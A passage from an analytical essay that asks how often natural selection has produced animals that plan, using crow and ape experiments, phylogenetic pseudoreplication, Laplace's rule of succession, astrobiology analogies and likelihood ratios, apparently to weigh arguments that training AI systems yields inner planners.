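To prevent this, Boeckle and colleagues taught crows to use three tools, each of which worked on a different apparatus. They used one pair, a stick and a tube, to teach the crows the order of events. A crow saw the apparatus, chose an object in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. In the real test, the crow saw one of the other two apparatuses, so it needed a stone on some trials and a hook on others. Simple associative learning would favour the stick, which had brought the most food in this sequence.

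Nine crows started training and four reached the test. Three passed, choosing correctly 9, 7 and 7 times out of 10, and the fourth chose correctly 3 times. Guessing among the five objects would give about 2 correct choices. If the crows had learned to ignore the two objects that weren't tools, guessing would succeed a third of the time, but the three still did better than that.

Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation, but they cannot completely rule it out. The crows had already learned which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the apparatus for five minutes might be enough to make the matching tool attractive, without any comparison of outcomes. Lind's model does not include such a memory, so the experiment counts against the model as it stands. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review of bird cognition, reports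 that the same species can plan up to three steps ahead with parts of the problem out of sight, which would be harder to explain by one remembered pairing.

Recent reviews have not settled the matter. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, concludes that animals show "some evidence" of planning for the future. Zentall mainly discusses memory of particular events, and argues that if researchers explicitly train an animal to remember something, they cannot easily tell a memory of the event from a learned rule. The ape and raven tests have a similar weakness, because researchers first trained the animals to use the objects they would later have to choose. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) notes that there is some evidence that animals prepare for future events, but that researchers still debate whether animals mentally represent those events and deliberately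 plan for them, which is what matters for counting inner planners.

### What counting by degrees does to the total

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the count to be high. In *The Road to Wanting*, they ask why natural selection stumbles across wanting "over and over", and answer that animals survive better if their strategies work against many different obstacles. Their examples range from a rigid thermostat to animals with increasingly flexible behavior.

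The digger wasp is a little more flexible. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and checks inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during this check, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a beaver is more flexible still. It may have a broad goal such as stopping a leak, and can look for a different kind of twig if the first ones break. They admit that they are speculating and are not experts on beavers.

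These examples support the view that selection often favours flexible behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that it often produces search. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the wasp that caught on may have been following slightly less rigid rules. So wanting may have evolved "over and over" even if planning did not.

They also hold that the change from memorized routines to planning is gradual. If so, a yes-or-no count depends on where researchers set the threshold for planning. Suppose they rate ten lineages from 0 to 10 on how much their behaviour depends on comparing predicted outcomes, and get the invented scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The share of lineages that count as planners is 10 percent with a threshold of 8, 30 percent with a threshold of 5, and 80 percent with a threshold of 2.

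One option is to report planning scores instead of a count. Scores would preserve more information, but nobody has a scale that can place a wasp, a raven and a person. Until someone does, any rate should be reported with the threshold used to count something as a planner. A rate of 80 percent at the lowest threshold is very little evidence of how often selection produces something that plans the way people do.

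A looser standard for planning can also reduce the number of times planning appears to have evolved, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares might expect. Suppose the sequences in the rats' brains count as planning. Rats and apes are both mammals, and their common ancestor may already have had such sequences. In that case, thousands more species would count as planners, but rats and apes would share a single origin.

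### Why related species do not count separately

All hominins could have inherited planning from one ancestor, and so could all great apes. Mulcahy and Call infer from their results that the skills needed for planning evolved before 14 million years ago, when all living great apes had a common ancestor. Kabadayi and Osvath add that monkeys do not solve planning tasks, which suggests that the skills arose within the ape lineage. On this reading, if chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans plan, their planning and human planning count as one success, unless human planning is different enough to count as a new trait.

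Biologists face a harder version of the problem when they test whether two traits evolve together. The rate claim proposes a link of this kind, between selection for general competence and planning. Maddison and FitzJohn showed in 2015 that common statistical tests indicate a strong link between two traits even if the whole pattern comes from a single event. They called this "phylogenetic pseudoreplication". A phylogeny is a family tree of species, and pseudoreplication means treating copies of one result as separate results.

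In one of their cases, which they named Darwin's scenario, two traits arise once each on the same branch and appear together in every descendant. *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Gardner and Organ, 2021) gives the example of hair and mammary glands. Each evolved only once in mammals, so no repeated pattern shows that one goes with the other, yet a commonly used test supports the view that their evolution was correlated. In the other case, the unreplicated burst, one trait arises once and a second trait then starts to appear and disappear within the group that has the first.

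Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why the test gives this answer in Darwin's scenario. Let T be the total length of all the branches in the tree, and t the length of the branch on which both traits arose. If the traits are unrelated, each has a probability of t/T of arising on that branch, so the probability for both is (t/T)². If one trait always brings the other with it, only one event has to happen there, and the probability is t/T. The likelihood ratio in favour of a link is therefore

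(t/T) ÷ (t/T)² = T/t

If the branch makes up a fiftieth of the tree's total length, the ratio is 50. Adding enough species with neither trait to double that length raises the ratio to 100. The evidence then seems twice as strong, although the two traits still arose together only once.

Uyeda and colleagues see some merit in the test. The two traits arose on the same branch and neither appeared or disappeared anywhere else in the tree, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they were unrelated. But the calculation assumes that researchers chose the traits without knowing where they occur. In practice, biologists often study a trait because it defines a group, as hair and milk do for mammals. Someone who picks large brains and planning because humans have both has made a similar choice, and could strengthen the apparent link between them just by adding species with neither trait, such as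 more beetles, to the tree.

As a remedy, Uyeda and colleagues propose comparing the suspected link with a model in which a one-off event explains the pattern. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, argue that the fault lies mainly in the models. They simulated 100 data sets for each of Maddison and FitzJohn's scenarios, on trees of 100 living species. In the standard comparison, the independent model never had the most support. The correlated model received about 93 percent of the support on average in Darwin's scenario and over 99.9 percent in the unreplicated burst.

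According to Boyko and Beaulieu, this happens because the usual independent model assumes that each trait changes at the same rate everywhere in the tree. If evolution speeds up in one group, only the correlated model is flexible enough to fit the data, so it scores better even when the traits are unrelated. When they added an independent model in which rates could vary for some hidden reason, support for correlation dropped drastically. They also point out that in Darwin's scenario the standard model has to estimate rates of change to and from combinations that no species has, such as hair without mammary glands. The data contain almost no information about those rates.

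Boyko and Beaulieu object to describing the problem as a failure to allow for pseudoreplication, but an argument from one lineage is still weak under their diagnosis, because a better model can remove a false correlation without adding a second event. To get more events, researchers have to design studies with as many independent changes as possible, as Gardner and Organ recommend.

The separate species still have some value as evidence. Uyeda and colleagues recall that Joseph Felsenstein, whose 1985 article made biologists take shared ancestry seriously, noted an exception for traits that respond almost instantly to current selection. Planning probably does not evolve that fast, but each ape species has had millions of years to lose the ability if it was not useful. If all of them have kept it, that is some evidence that planning stays useful once an animal has it, though it tells us little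 about how often planning evolves.

Failures to evolve planning shouldn't be counted by species either. Suppose a group of 500 species descends from one ancestor that could not plan, and none of them plans today. Counting 500 failures would exaggerate the evidence, because close relatives inherited similar brains and often similar ways of life. One failure would probably be too few, because the branches have faced different conditions since they split. The right number depends on how many separate opportunities the group had to evolve planning, which nobody has counted. But it makes no sense to count successes by origin and failures by species, for example by dividing one origin of planning in apes by the number of mammal species.

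### A low count and a high count

On a strict count, planning evolved once. Lind's model accounts for the behavior of the apes and ravens, inborn specialization might explain the jays, and a remembered association might explain the crows. Someone who accepts all three explanations would count only humans, who can describe the alternatives they considered.

A more generous count starts with two origins, one in the great apes and one in the corvids. Kabadayi and Osvath think the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, which lived around 320 million years ago, is unlikely to have had advanced planning. Scrub-jays, ravens and New Caledonian crows are all corvids, so they most likely count as one origin. They could count as more than one if the first corvids did not plan. The scrub-jay result failed to replicate in Canada jays, which could mean that the first corvids did not plan, that Canada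 jays lost the ability, or that the original result was a fluke.

Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, would be a third origin of planning, but the case for them is much weaker. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, which surveys animal research as background to a paper on human decisions, mentions flexible, future-oriented foraging in cuttlefish and an ability to wait for a better reward. Waiting shows self-control, not necessarily planning, and an animal could use learned values alone to adjust its foraging to what it expects. Neither behavior is as demanding a test of planning as the one used on New Caledonian crows.

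| Standard for success | Lineages that pass | Independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| Search that no associative explanation could account for | Humans | 1 |
| Success on tests with delayed tool use or food storing | Great apes (with humans), corvids | 2 |
| The same, plus future-oriented foraging and waiting | Great apes (with humans), corvids, cephalopods | 3 |
| Brain activity that runs ahead along a route | Rats, and perhaps many other vertebrates | Unknown, possibly 1 |

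A reasonable estimate is that planning evolved one to three times. Two seems the best single figure if the crow result holds up in more birds, because that experiment is the hardest to explain without planning. But the result comes from only three crows, and a model with a better memory than Lind's might reproduce it.

More tests could raise the high count. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a 2022 review, reports that nobody had yet tried the more sophisticated planning tests on parrots. In a simpler study, six of eight Goffin's cockatoos held on to a tool between one piece of food and the next, which might be a first step towards planning or just a way to avoid picking it up again. Elephants are another candidate. Researchers are interested in both groups partly because of their reputation for cleverness, and if researchers test mainly the animals they expect to pass, successes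 will accumulate faster than failures. The non-human origins still have one advantage over the human one, because people could be asking about planning even if crows had never evolved it.

Even three origins would not be fully independent. Apes, corvids and cephalopods all inherited neurons from an ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, and Lind notes that most vertebrates and invertebrates can do both kinds of learning in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lineage has a 1 in 100 chance of evolving neurons that can learn, and that a lineage with such neurons then has a 1 in 2 chance of evolving planning, so that the chance of both is 1 in 200. Three planning lineages that inherited the same kind of neurons would provide three pieces of evidence about the chance of evolving planning once a lineage has those neurons, but only one about the chance of evolving the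 neurons.

This does no harm if the rate is meant to apply only to lineages that already had neurons. But apes and corvids also share a vertebrate brain with a hippocampus, the region that produced the route sequences in rats. Kabadayi and Osvath leave open whether planning in the two groups came from parallelism, in which similar changes act on the same inherited parts, or from convergence, in which different parts come to do the same job. Veit and colleagues are similarly unsure whether a pattern of brain activity that crows and primates share when they notice a faint image came from a common ancestor or from convergence. Cephalopods split off long before birds and mammals did, so a clear case of planning in an octopus or cuttlefish would be stronger evidence of independent evolution than another case in a bird.

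The count may also be too low because some planners have died out without leaving any sign. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared evolutionary innovations that appear to be unique with others that evolved repeatedly, and found that the apparently unique ones are older. Either evolution repeated itself less in the distant past, or the older innovations also evolved more than once and we have lost the evidence. A small group that evolved the same innovation and then went extinct may leave no fossils, so the surviving example looks like the only one.

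Planning is especially easy to lose in this way because comparing possible actions leaves no trace in fossils. The fossils of a dinosaur that planned its hunts might look much like those of one that did not. Vermeij's point applies most strongly to the oldest step, the origin of nervous systems, and less to planning in apes, which is more recent. It also does not show that planning was common. Most extinct lineages left no evidence of whether they planned, and recovering the missing ones would add failures as well as successes, so the estimated rate could rise or fall.

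## Estimating a rate from one success

Dividing successes by trials doesn't help much when there is only one trial. The human lineage alone gives a success rate of 100 percent, and a single failure would have given zero, with no allowance for luck in either case. The traditional remedy is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which combines the observed cases with a prior over the possible rates.

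### One success with a uniform prior

Call the rate p. Suppose that before looking at any lineage we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally probable. This is the uniform prior, and its density is 1 everywhere. We then look at one lineage and find that it plans. If the rate is p, the probability of that result is p, so we multiply the prior density by p. The area under the resulting line is only one half, and probabilities have to add up to 1, so we double it:

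posterior density = 2p

Rates near 90 percent are now nine times as probable as rates near 10 percent. To get the chance that the next lineage plans, we average p over this density:

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The same steps for k successes in n trials give the general rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The estimate of two-thirds is very uncertain. The probability that the rate is below any value x is x², so there is still a one in four chance that it is below one half. The central 95 percent interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.99. Only tiny rates seem to be ruled out. The one success lowers the probability of a rate below 1 percent from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the uniform prior already made such rates very unlikely.

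This calculation is more than 250 years old. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes how Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay in 1764, imagined a person newly brought into the world and watching the sun. Price said that after the sun had returned once, the odds were 3 to 1 that its chance of returning was better than even. Those odds match the quarter of the probability that lies below one half. However, Price did not count the sun's first appearance, which he took to show only that the event was possible. If we treated humans like that first appearance, their planning would establish the existence claim and leave the uniform prior on the rate unchanged.

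Inference from a single case can badly mislead some of the people who make it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a woman who knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States except that she was born in Wales. With a uniform prior, her probability that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Someone born in Monaco would reach the same 3/4 probability that Monaco has more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads people who get unusual data, and that anyone who thinks the model makes such data too improbable should change the model. With human evolution as our only case, we can't tell whether our data are unusual in this way.

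### Starting somewhere other than one half

Before any evidence, the uniform prior gives a 50 percent chance that the first lineage will plan. Zabell calls this appeal to indifference the "Achilles's heel" of the rule. Suppose we divide lineages without planners into those that rely on inherited routines and those that rely on learned habits. If we treat the three outcomes as equally likely, the chance of planning starts at one third. The philosopher W. E. Johnson's version of the rule for several outcomes then gives 50 percent after one success, compared with 67 percent with only two outcomes, even though the evidence is the same.

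Laplace knew that the rule applied only to people with no other information. He used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Price gave a similar warning. Biologists know a good deal about brains and selection, so they are not in the position of Price's newcomer.

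To start from a different probability, we can use a Beta prior, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b behave like successes and failures seen in advance. The chance of success on the first trial is a/(a + b). One success adds 1 to a, so the chance on the next trial becomes

(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives a = b = 1/2, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's prior takes this to the limit with a = b = 0. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, explains its appeal for estimating how often life arises on other planets. Life might arise on almost all suitable planets or on almost none, but it would be odd if the laws of nature were so finely balanced that it arose on about half. Someone could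 make the same argument about how often selection produces planners. The area under Haldane's density is infinite, so it is not a proper probability distribution. This is still true after one success, so the 100 percent in the table below is only a limit.

| Prior | a | b | Before any case | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 100% (limit) | 100% (limit) |
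| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 1 percent, strength 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | About 50% | 67% |
| 1 percent, strength 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% | 10% | About 18% |
| 1 percent, strength 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The last three rows matter most for the argument from human evolution. Three people initially agree that the chance of a planner is 1 percent, and all count the same single case as a success. After seeing it, one puts the chance at about 50 percent, another at 10 percent and the third at 2 percent.

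### What prior strength means

They differ in the strength of their priors, which is the sum a + b. If s is the strength and m the starting probability, the estimate after one success is

(s × m + 1)/(s + 1)

This average gives the starting probability weight s and the new case weight 1. With a strength of 1, the human case counts for half of the result, and with a strength of 100 it counts for less than a hundredth.

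Strength also describes what a person believes about the rate before seeing the case. With a strength of 100, nearly all the probability lies on rates below 3 percent, so even after a success, the most likely explanation is luck. With a strength of 1, half the probability lies on rates below 10⁻³⁰, which in practice means never, and the average is 1 percent only because there is a small chance that the rate is substantial. A success would be nearly impossible at rates that low, so seeing one all but rules them out and leaves a distribution that is almost uniform.

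Few people who say "about 1 percent" have thought about which of these they mean. One way to choose is by the evidence behind the estimate. If someone has examined 100 comparable lineages and found one planner, a strength of about 100 is reasonable, as long as that planner isn't humans, because the calculation would then count them twice. If the 1 percent is a guess based on a theory that might be completely wrong, the strength should be much lower.

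Someone persuaded by the theoretical arguments for planners might instead start at 50 percent with a strength of 10. One success would raise the estimate to only 55 percent.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried more systematically to give reasons for such numbers. The report forecast when researchers would develop AGI, using little more than the fact that they had been trying since 1956 without success and deliberately ignoring evidence of how close they had come. Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of failure, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. It also implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year. Davidson considered this far too high and based the first-year probability on similar undertakings, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. This gave a range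 of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year. The central forecast for 2036 fell to 8 percent, with other plausible choices giving 1 to 18 percent.

Davidson chose the prior's strength by setting the number of "virtual successes", the parameter *a* in the Beta prior, and rejecting values with odd consequences. The preferred value was close to 1. With that value, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies about a 50% chance of success within 300 years. The last row of the table has this form. Applied to lineages, this setting would imply that one success roughly doubles any small rate.

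Davidson found that the number of virtual successes made little difference within the plausible range, but the evidence in that forecast was all failures. A single failure would lower the three 1 percent priors in the table to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 percent, which differ little, whereas a single success would raise them to values ranging from 2 to 50 percent. Since the evidence in the human case is a single success, the prior's strength needs at least as much justification as the starting probability.

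One could adapt Davidson's method to planning by asking how often lineages have evolved other complex and demanding abilities when conditions favoured them. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. But to estimate a rate, one must also count the lineages that would have benefited from flight and never evolved it, and these are no easier to count than the missed opportunities for planning.

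### How the number of failures changes the rate

The calculation so far has included only one lineage. Once we add others, the choice of class can matter more than the choice of prior. With a uniform prior and invented counts, the rule gives:

- 1 planner in 1 lineage: 2/3, or 67 percent
- 4 planners in 20 lineages: 5/22, or 23 percent
- 4 planners in 1,000 lineages: 5/1,002, or 0.5 percent

These differences are too large to be sampling error. The 95 percent interval is about 8 to 42 percent for 4 in 20 and about 0.2 to 1 percent for 4 in 1,000, so the two don't overlap. The choice of prior also barely matters with 1,000 lineages, since all six priors in the table give between 0.4 and 0.5 percent.

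The last two results can both be right. Suppose the 20 lineages are the large-brained members of the 1,000 and include all four planners. Then the share of planners among the 1,000 is the share with large brains multiplied by the share of those that plan, or 2 percent × 20 percent = 0.4 percent. Brewer and colleagues use this rule for nested groups to argue that conclusions about populations do not depend on the reference class, provided it is large enough for the question. For lineages, the rule shows that the two classes are suited to different questions. We can't use it to determine whether training a network resembles selection on any animal or selection on an animal that already has a large brain.

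The uniform prior also makes it almost impossible to confirm the strongest claim about the rate, that selection for general competence always produces a planner. According to a formula that the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918, after one success the probability that all of 1,000 lineages will yield planners is 2/1,001, or about 0.2 percent, because the prior made that outcome very improbable from the start. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses another of Haldane's proposals, separate from his improper prior, for giving universal claims a positive probability. For example, we could put half the prior on a rate of exactly 100 percent and spread the rest evenly. One success would then raise the probability of the universal claim from 50 to 67 percent, although a single genuine failure would refute it.

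### Where lineages break the assumptions

The rule of succession assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order and identity of the trials make no difference. With a uniform prior, the probability of success, failure, success, success is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Any other order of three successes and one failure has the same probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone judges an endless series of trials exchangeable, their beliefs have the same form as beliefs about a single unknown rate. Zabell considers this a profound achievement, because it replaces vague claims that nature is uniform with a judgement people can examine. Exchangeability doesn't determine a unique estimate, so people with different priors may still disagree after one trial, although they will come to agree after many.

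It is hard to defend treating lineages as exchangeable. It matters which lineages plan, because learning that chimpanzees plan tells us more about bonobos than about squid. Order might matter too. A lineage that has evolved planning may take over the ways of life in which planning is useful, making competitors less likely to evolve it. Zabell notes that the logician John Venn objected to the rule with cases in which past successes make future ones less likely. We could treat lineages as exchangeable only within groups that had similar ancestors and faced similar conditions, but then each group would have its own rate, and the human case would be direct evidence about only one of them.

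The rule also needs a well-defined trial. A trial could be a whole lineage or a fixed stretch of time within it. Suppose a lineage has had neurons for 500 million years. If the whole lineage is one trial, the uniform prior gives it a 50 percent chance of producing a planner. If each million years is a trial and we put the uniform prior on the chance per million years, the same lineage has a 99.8 percent chance, before we look at any evidence from animals. Davidson met a milder version of this problem. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raised one central estimate from 4 to 8 percent, and counting increases in computing power raised it to 15 percent. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* denied that a "first trial" is clearly defined and called the approach useless. That is too harsh if the numbers serve only to show what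 follows from a person's assumptions, but the objection is stronger for evolution, which has no standard unit for counting attempts.

We also have to be able to recognize a success. Apes and ravens may pass planning tests through associative learning, and astronomers face the same difficulty when a gas that suggests life could have come from ordinary chemistry. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, gives the chance of a positive result as

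1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

where f is the share of planets on which life produces the signal and C is the chance that something else does. Swapping f and C leaves the formula unchanged, so a count of positive results cannot separate them. If astronomers claim no prior knowledge of either, they would have to survey at least about 10,000 planets before they could get strong evidence of life. One proposed telescope would survey about 25.

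Kipping suggests comparing two groups of planets that should differ in how often they have life but not in how often they give false positives. With 24 planets, about a quarter of the possible outcomes would be strong detections. Biologists could similarly give the same test to lineages from varied environments and lineages from stable ones. But the false-positive rate would have to be the same in both groups, and it may not be, because animals from varied environments may be better at associative learning.

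Finally, the rule assumes that nobody picked the case for its outcome, which would be true if someone drew a lineage at random and then found that it plans. People who start from their own lineage violate this assumption, and correcting for that can weaken the evidence more than the figures above suggest.

### Astrobiology's single case

Astronomers who want to know how often life arises on suitable planets have one confirmed success too. They also know that life on Earth began early, and many have taken this to mean that life starts easily.

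To test the inference, Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treated the origin of life as an event with a constant chance per unit of time, λ. If λ is high, life should start early. If it is very low, life will usually not start at all, but on the few planets where it does, it is equally likely to start at any time. People can find themselves only on a planet where life began early enough for them to evolve. Let Δt₁ be the longest that life could have taken to appear on Earth, and Δt₂ the longest it could have taken and still left time for us. The likelihood ratio in favour of a high λ over a very low one is then about

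Δt₂ ÷ Δt₁

With 3 billion years for Δt₂ and 0.2 billion for Δt₁, the ratio is 15. With less favourable but possible values of 0.9 and 0.8 billion years, it is only 1.1. Researchers conventionally call evidence strong only if the ratio is at least 10.

Spiegel and Turner then combined the more favourable figures with three priors. One was uniform in λ and another was uniform in 1/λ, the average wait for life to begin. Both gave posteriors almost identical to the priors, so someone using the first would conclude that life starts easily, and someone using the second that it hardly ever does. The third prior gave equal weight to each order of magnitude of λ between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years. With this prior, the evidence raised the estimate of λ but still left a 12 percent chance that it was below one per billion years, and a lower minimum would have made that chance larger. Lineweaver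 and Davis had earlier concluded that life was unlikely to be rare, which Spiegel and Turner attributed mostly to an unstated uniform prior in that analysis. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had also found the early start far from conclusive.

In the 2020 paper, Kipping looked for a result that did not depend on the prior. The model had two unknown rates, one for life starting and one for the evolution of beings able to study the question. Kipping compared two extremes rather than estimating how easily life starts. In one, life typically starts much faster than it did on Earth, and in the other it starts much more slowly. The odds favoring the fast extreme were at least about 3 to 1 based on undisputed microfossils, and about 9 to 1 based on disputed chemical traces in older rocks. Based on the late arrival of humans, the odds were about 3 to 2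 that intelligence rarely evolves.

In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) updated the calculation after other researchers dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The odds for a fast start rose to about 13 to 1. Kipping warns that the date may turn out to be wrong, and that planets like Earth may be rare even if life starts quickly on them. The result also depends on the choice of prior. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against a fast start would end at 100 to 13 against, which is a probability of about 12 percent for a fast start.

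Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, considered only the fact that life arose at least once in the galaxy, not when it arose. They calculated a lower bound, at 95 percent confidence, on the chance of life arising on a habitable planet. If the galaxy has 10,000 habitable planets, an optimist with a uniform prior would put the bound at about 5 percent both before and after considering Earth. A pessimist's bound would also hardly change. Someone who gave equal weight to each order of magnitude would raise the bound from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. With 10 million habitable planets, they would raise it only to 10⁻⁷, because life is then likely to arise at least once even if the chance on each planet is lower.

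The dispute has continued into 2026. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports Whitmire's argument that life on Earth is informative after all, because Earth was an ordinary example of its kind before life began. The paper accepts this but adds that inference from a single data point has limited significance. Brewer and colleagues showed that the likelihoods in Brewer's and Kipping's earlier papers are compatible, since they differ only in which facts they treat as data and which they assume. Brewer and colleagues still conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out that life is very rare.

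The timing argument provides almost no evidence when applied to planning. Our ancestors had neurons more than 500 million years ago. If planning arose within the ape lineage before 14 million years ago, it took up to about 486 million years. Spiegel and Turner's ratio is then at most 500/486, or about 1.03. Allowing time for planning apes to evolve into people who wonder about planning brings it even closer to 1. These dates are rough, and part of the delay may have been due to something else, such as the time needed to evolve bigger brains. But planning did not arise early, so the argument lacks the early arrival that gave astrobiologists their ratio of 13 to 1.

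A second origin would help much more. Spiegel and Turner found that independent life on Mars would greatly reduce the probability of a very low λ. Corvids, if they plan, are a comparable second case. With the 1 percent prior of strength 10, they would raise the estimate from 10 to about 18 percent. Counting monkeys as one failure would lower it to 16 percent, and every further failure would lower it more.

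## Measuring how strongly the case favours one hypothesis

With so few cases, an estimate of the rate depends mostly on the prior. To separate the evidence from the prior, we can compare two hypotheses about the rate by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. People who agree on those two probabilities get the same ratio, even if their priors differ. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) defends the likelihood ratio as the best measure of evidence.

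Suppose for now that the human lineage was picked at random from all the lineages that faced selection for general competence. If the rate of planners among them is 0.9, the chance of picking a lineage that plans is 0.9. If the rate is 0.1, the chance is 0.1, so the fact that humans plan favours the higher rate by a ratio of 9 to 1. Someone who considers only these two rates and gives the higher one a probability of 10 percent starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with even odds, or 50 percent.

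That is a big change for one observation, but it depends on comparing two rates that are far apart. Hardly anyone believes that the rate is exactly 0.9 or 0.1. People are more likely to ask whether selection usually produces planners, meaning that the rate is above one half. To calculate the ratio for this question, we have to decide how to spread probability over the rates each hypothesis allows. If we spread it evenly, the average rate is 0.75 if the rate is above one half and 0.25 if it is below. The ratio is then only 3, which raises a probability of 10 percent to 25 percent.

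*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) offers a stricter comparison for process tracing, a method social scientists use to explain individual events. It keeps the even spread above one half but sets the rival's rate to whichever value at or below one half best fits the evidence. After one success, that value is one half, so the ratio falls to 1.5 and a probability of 10 percent rises to about 14 percent.

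| Hypothesis about the rate | Rival | Likelihood ratio | 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 91 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17 percent |
| Anywhere above 0.5 | Anywhere below 0.5 | 3 | 25 percent |
| Anywhere above 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 | 1.5 | 14 percent |

With more than two hypotheses, the human case can nearly rule out one without making its opposite probable, even if the case is a fair draw. Suppose someone gives a probability of 10 percent to selection producing planners at a rate of 0.9, 30 percent to a rate of 0.5 and 60 percent to a rate of 0.01. After the human case, the three probabilities are about 37, 61 and 2 percent. Most of the probability lost by the lowest rate has gone to the middle one, so the case does not establish that selection nearly always produces planners.

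### When one observation is strong evidence

The top half of a likelihood ratio is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. If the rival hypothesis gave the case a probability of q, then

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/q

If q is one half, the observation can favour another hypothesis over the rival by at most 2 to 1, however well that hypothesis fits. If q is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1,000 to 1. One observation can therefore be strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it was improbable under the rival.

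Astronomers made such an observation in August 2017. Detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, and about 1.7 seconds later the Fermi satellite recorded a short burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. Astronomers had long suspected that these mergers cause short gamma-ray bursts, but had only indirect evidence. The rival hypothesis was that the two signals were unrelated.

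In *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017), the LIGO, Virgo, Fermi and INTEGRAL teams calculated how improbable that was. Fermi had recorded 351 short bursts in 3,324 days, and its detector was on for 85 percent of that time. The chance of an unrelated burst within 1.74 seconds of the merger, before or after, was therefore

2 × 1.74 seconds × 351 ÷ (3,324 days × 0.85) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

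The teams then randomly shifted and rotated the sky maps of earlier bursts and found that two unrelated positions would agree this well about 1 time in 100. Multiplying the two chances gives 1 in 20 million, so the ceiling is 20 million.

The actual ratio is lower, because a merger's gamma rays may point away from Earth or be too faint to detect. But even if such a close match had only a 1 in 1,000 chance under the merger hypothesis, the ratio would still be 20,000. Taking the figure of 1.74 seconds from the data also makes little difference. One of the teams' searches allowed for gamma rays from one second before the merger to five seconds after it, and using that window only lowers the maximum ratio to about 12 million.

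The event was also strong evidence against many theories of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Sakstein and Jain (2025), in *The Speed of Gravity and the Fate of Dark Energy*, explain that large classes of these theories predicted that gravity and light would travel at appreciably different speeds. But the two signals arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for over 100 million years.

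Despite a ceiling of 20 million, the teams concluded only that neutron-star mergers cause at least some short gamma-ray bursts. They could not determine from one event what share of bursts come from mergers, just as we cannot determine from the human case alone how often selection produces inner planners.

A high upper bound on the likelihood ratio also doesn't guarantee a high ratio. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) gives the example of a coin-flipping experiment with a five-sigma result, which scientists usually treat as overwhelming evidence that the coin is biased. If the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over every possible bias, the likelihood ratio slightly favours a fair coin. A common upper bound on the ratio is about a thousand times higher because it uses the alternative that best fits the data.

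Someone who sees that humans plan and then proposes that selection *always* produces planners is choosing an alternative in the same way. That hypothesis reaches the ceiling exactly, but few people would have proposed it beforehand.

### Pope and Mowshowitz on causes peculiar to evolution

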